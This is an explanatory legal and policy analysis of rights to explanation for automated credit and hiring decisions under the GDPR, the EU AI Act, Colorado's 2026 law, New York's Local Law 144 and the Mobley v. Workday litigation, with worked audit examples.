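In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation must contain. A phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The court in Vienna suspected that the information she had received was wrong, because it indicated very good credit.

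An expert for the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice chose a less technical standard. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only a complex formula would not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

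The expert's list would have suited the three-parameter score, but the applicant would learn nothing from a list of 351,501 parameters. The Court's standard is closer to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with one fewer missed payment, you would have scored 0.5 and got the loan". The lender can support that statement by running the altered application through the version of the model that scored her.

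A company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking an explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the judge can examine the material in private. Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that national law can't decide the outcome in advance. A lender can therefore keep its parameters from competitors while an official checks its explanation against those parameters.

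### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess credit or screen job applicants. Providers will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, document and test the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers will have to appoint competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months. Deployers that assess people's credit will also have to consider the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

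These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. According to its preamble, delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Systems that private companies already use by the new date will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A lender could therefore avoid the duties for years by introducing its model before then and leaving the design largely unchanged, so an auditor should ask for dated records of every change.

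Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The amendment did not postpone the article, which applies from 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that dates the amendment doesn't mention stay the same. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether the applicant could use the right before then.

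For now, a loan applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR. The right it gives her concerns purely automated decisions, so Article 86 of the EU AI Act should eventually help most when a loan officer really makes the decision with a model's help.

The 2026 amendment also helps auditors by allowing deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

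### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the replacement no longer requires risk-management programmes, impact assessments or reasonable care.

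The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. His office published a draft in August and a revised one in October.

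The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires notices, records and human review. If a model materially influenced the refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the model's name and version and the types and sources of personal data the model used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a human to reconsider her application "to the extent commercially reasonable". The lender must keep records for three years.

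The statute doesn't expressly require the lender to say why it refused her. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed draft rules that would require the lender to give the principal reasons. A lender whose federal notice already contains everything Colorado requires doesn't have to send another.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of a full-time job. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that individuals cannot sue under the law and that it exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. Individuals can still sue under existing anti-discrimination law, and complying with the new law is no defence.

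### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions must have had an independent auditor test the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty to audit, although the published ratio may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

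Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no automated tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool assists their decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

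The city has not checked compliance very thoroughly either. Its enforcement agency found one case of non-compliance in a sample of 32 companies it reviewed. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### An equal ratio with unequal treatment

An employer can publish a perfect ratio while its tool treats individuals differently because of their race. Suppose a screening tool gives white applicants credit for a degree but ignores the degrees of Black applicants:

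| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a degree | 35 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Without a degree | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

The impact ratio is 1, so the audit that New York requires would find no disparity. An auditor who compared Black graduates with white graduates would find a ratio of 20 ÷ 35, or 0.57. To check whether race was responsible, the auditor could resubmit the 100 Black graduates' applications under typically white names. If the 20 who passed still pass and 15 others now pass too, the tool rejected those 15 because of the race their names suggested.

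In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees had passed a promotion test only about 68% as often as white employees, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The US Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates did not defeat the claim of the Black employees who had failed the test, because the law protects each individual. An employer would therefore be unwise to treat a single published ratio as a legal defence.

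### What the Workday case has decided

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American lawsuit over software that Workday sells to other employers for screening job applicants. According to HR Dive, Derek Mobley said that since 2017 he had applied for over 100 jobs at companies that use the software and been rejected every time. He inferred that software was responsible because many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night. Rejected applicants seldom have better evidence than this when they first sue.

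On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the applicants had alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters, and that the judge held it could be directly liable for what it does there. She also allowed a claim that the tools screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, without deciding whether the bias exists, because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it.

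Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises an earlier ruling in which the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' agent. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 a judge refused Workday an immediate appeal over the applicants' age-bias claims.

These rulings concern who may sue and under which laws. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

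Even if that is true, it does not answer the disparate impact claims, because a practice can disadvantage a group without using the protected trait. Selection rates among similarly qualified applicants and tests of suspected proxies, such as gaps in employment, would be much better evidence for either side.

### Reviewers who cannot check the reasons

Under Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review," the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the model's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output.

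The last requirement may be impossible to meet. Suppose a loan officer reviews the lender's refusal of the woman whom the 200-variable network scored at 0.31. If nobody at the lender can reliably say what produced that score, the officer cannot check whether the reasons were sound. The officer can still read her bank statements and decide the application again. That may well get her the loan, but it replaces the model's score without examining it, and any fault in the model could still affect applicants who don't ask for a review.

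An auditor can at least test whether the score sways reviewers' decisions. Suppose the lender sends 400 refused applications to its reviewers and hides the score for a random half. If the reviewers approve 40 of the 200 without a score and only 8 of those with one, seeing the score lowers the approval rate by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 22. The auditor can also plant obvious errors, such as an income of $4,000 in place of $40,000, and count how many the reviewers catch.

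California gives companies a stronger incentive than Colorado does to claim that their reviewers are independent. Its rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover only systems that substantially replace human decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A system is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado also covers tools that assist a decision, if they materially influence it. A lender's model could therefore be exempt in California, because a loan officer meets the three conditions, but still covered in Colorado.

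### Evidence for one refusal

In the refused applicant's case, the lender would need different evidence for each duty. The table omits New York's audit law because that law covers only employment.

| Duty | What it mainly demands | Evidence the lender should have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation B | A reason | The factors named in her letter, how the lender chose them, and the effect of changing each one |
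| GDPR | A reason | A plain account of which data it used and how, and technical details that a court can inspect |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Records and oversight | Test results, checks of the training data, logs of her application, and the overseer's training |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | A notice, records and a reviewer | The model's version, the sources of her data, the 30-day notice, and the reviewer's notes |
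| Anti-discrimination law | A result, and often a justification | Approval rates by group, comparisons of similar applicants, name swaps, and evidence that the factors predict repayment |

None of the first four would show that the refusal was fair. The reason given in an accurate letter or recorded in a complete log can still be discriminatory.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Deployers object to the cost of producing all this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has published no figures for the cost of compliance and may finish its rules only shortly before they take effect. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules appear. It also considers it unworkable for companies to name every source of an applicant's data, including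 the sources a data broker used, and would prefer that they list categories such as "public records".

The request for time to trace suppliers' data seems reasonable, because a lender may have to renegotiate its contracts with them first. The request is less persuasive when it covers giving reasons for a refusal, because US lenders have had to do that for decades.

The Chamber also objects to the October draft's presumption that a model's output materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer might independently reach the same conclusion. The objection is correct, but the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which the experiment with hidden scores could provide.

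On secrecy, Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. For a simple model, this is easy. Suppose three applicants compare their letters:

- $40,000 and two missed payments: 0.3
- $60,000 and one missed payment: 0.6
- $100,000 and no missed payments: 1.0

If they know the form of the formula, they have three equations with three unknowns, and the only solution is the lender's exact parameters, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2. Three scores would reveal very little about a network with 351,501 parameters, although a competitor who collected thousands of scores could train an approximate copy. The easiest models to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy, which gives lenders a commercial reason to prefer opaque ones.

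The Chamber wants companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. The applicant would not then know whether she had missed the threshold by 0.01 or by 0.4. Colorado's statute lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it has done so, which leaves the company to judge its own claim of secrecy unless the attorney general steps in. The EU's procedure seems better, because someone independent sees the secret and decides how much of it the applicant needs.

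The risk that people will use an explanation to game the system is a weak objection to telling someone to pay their bills on time. It is a much stronger objection to explaining fraud checks, because a thief who learns which detail got a transaction flagged can change it next time. Colorado's law accordingly exempts fraud prevention.
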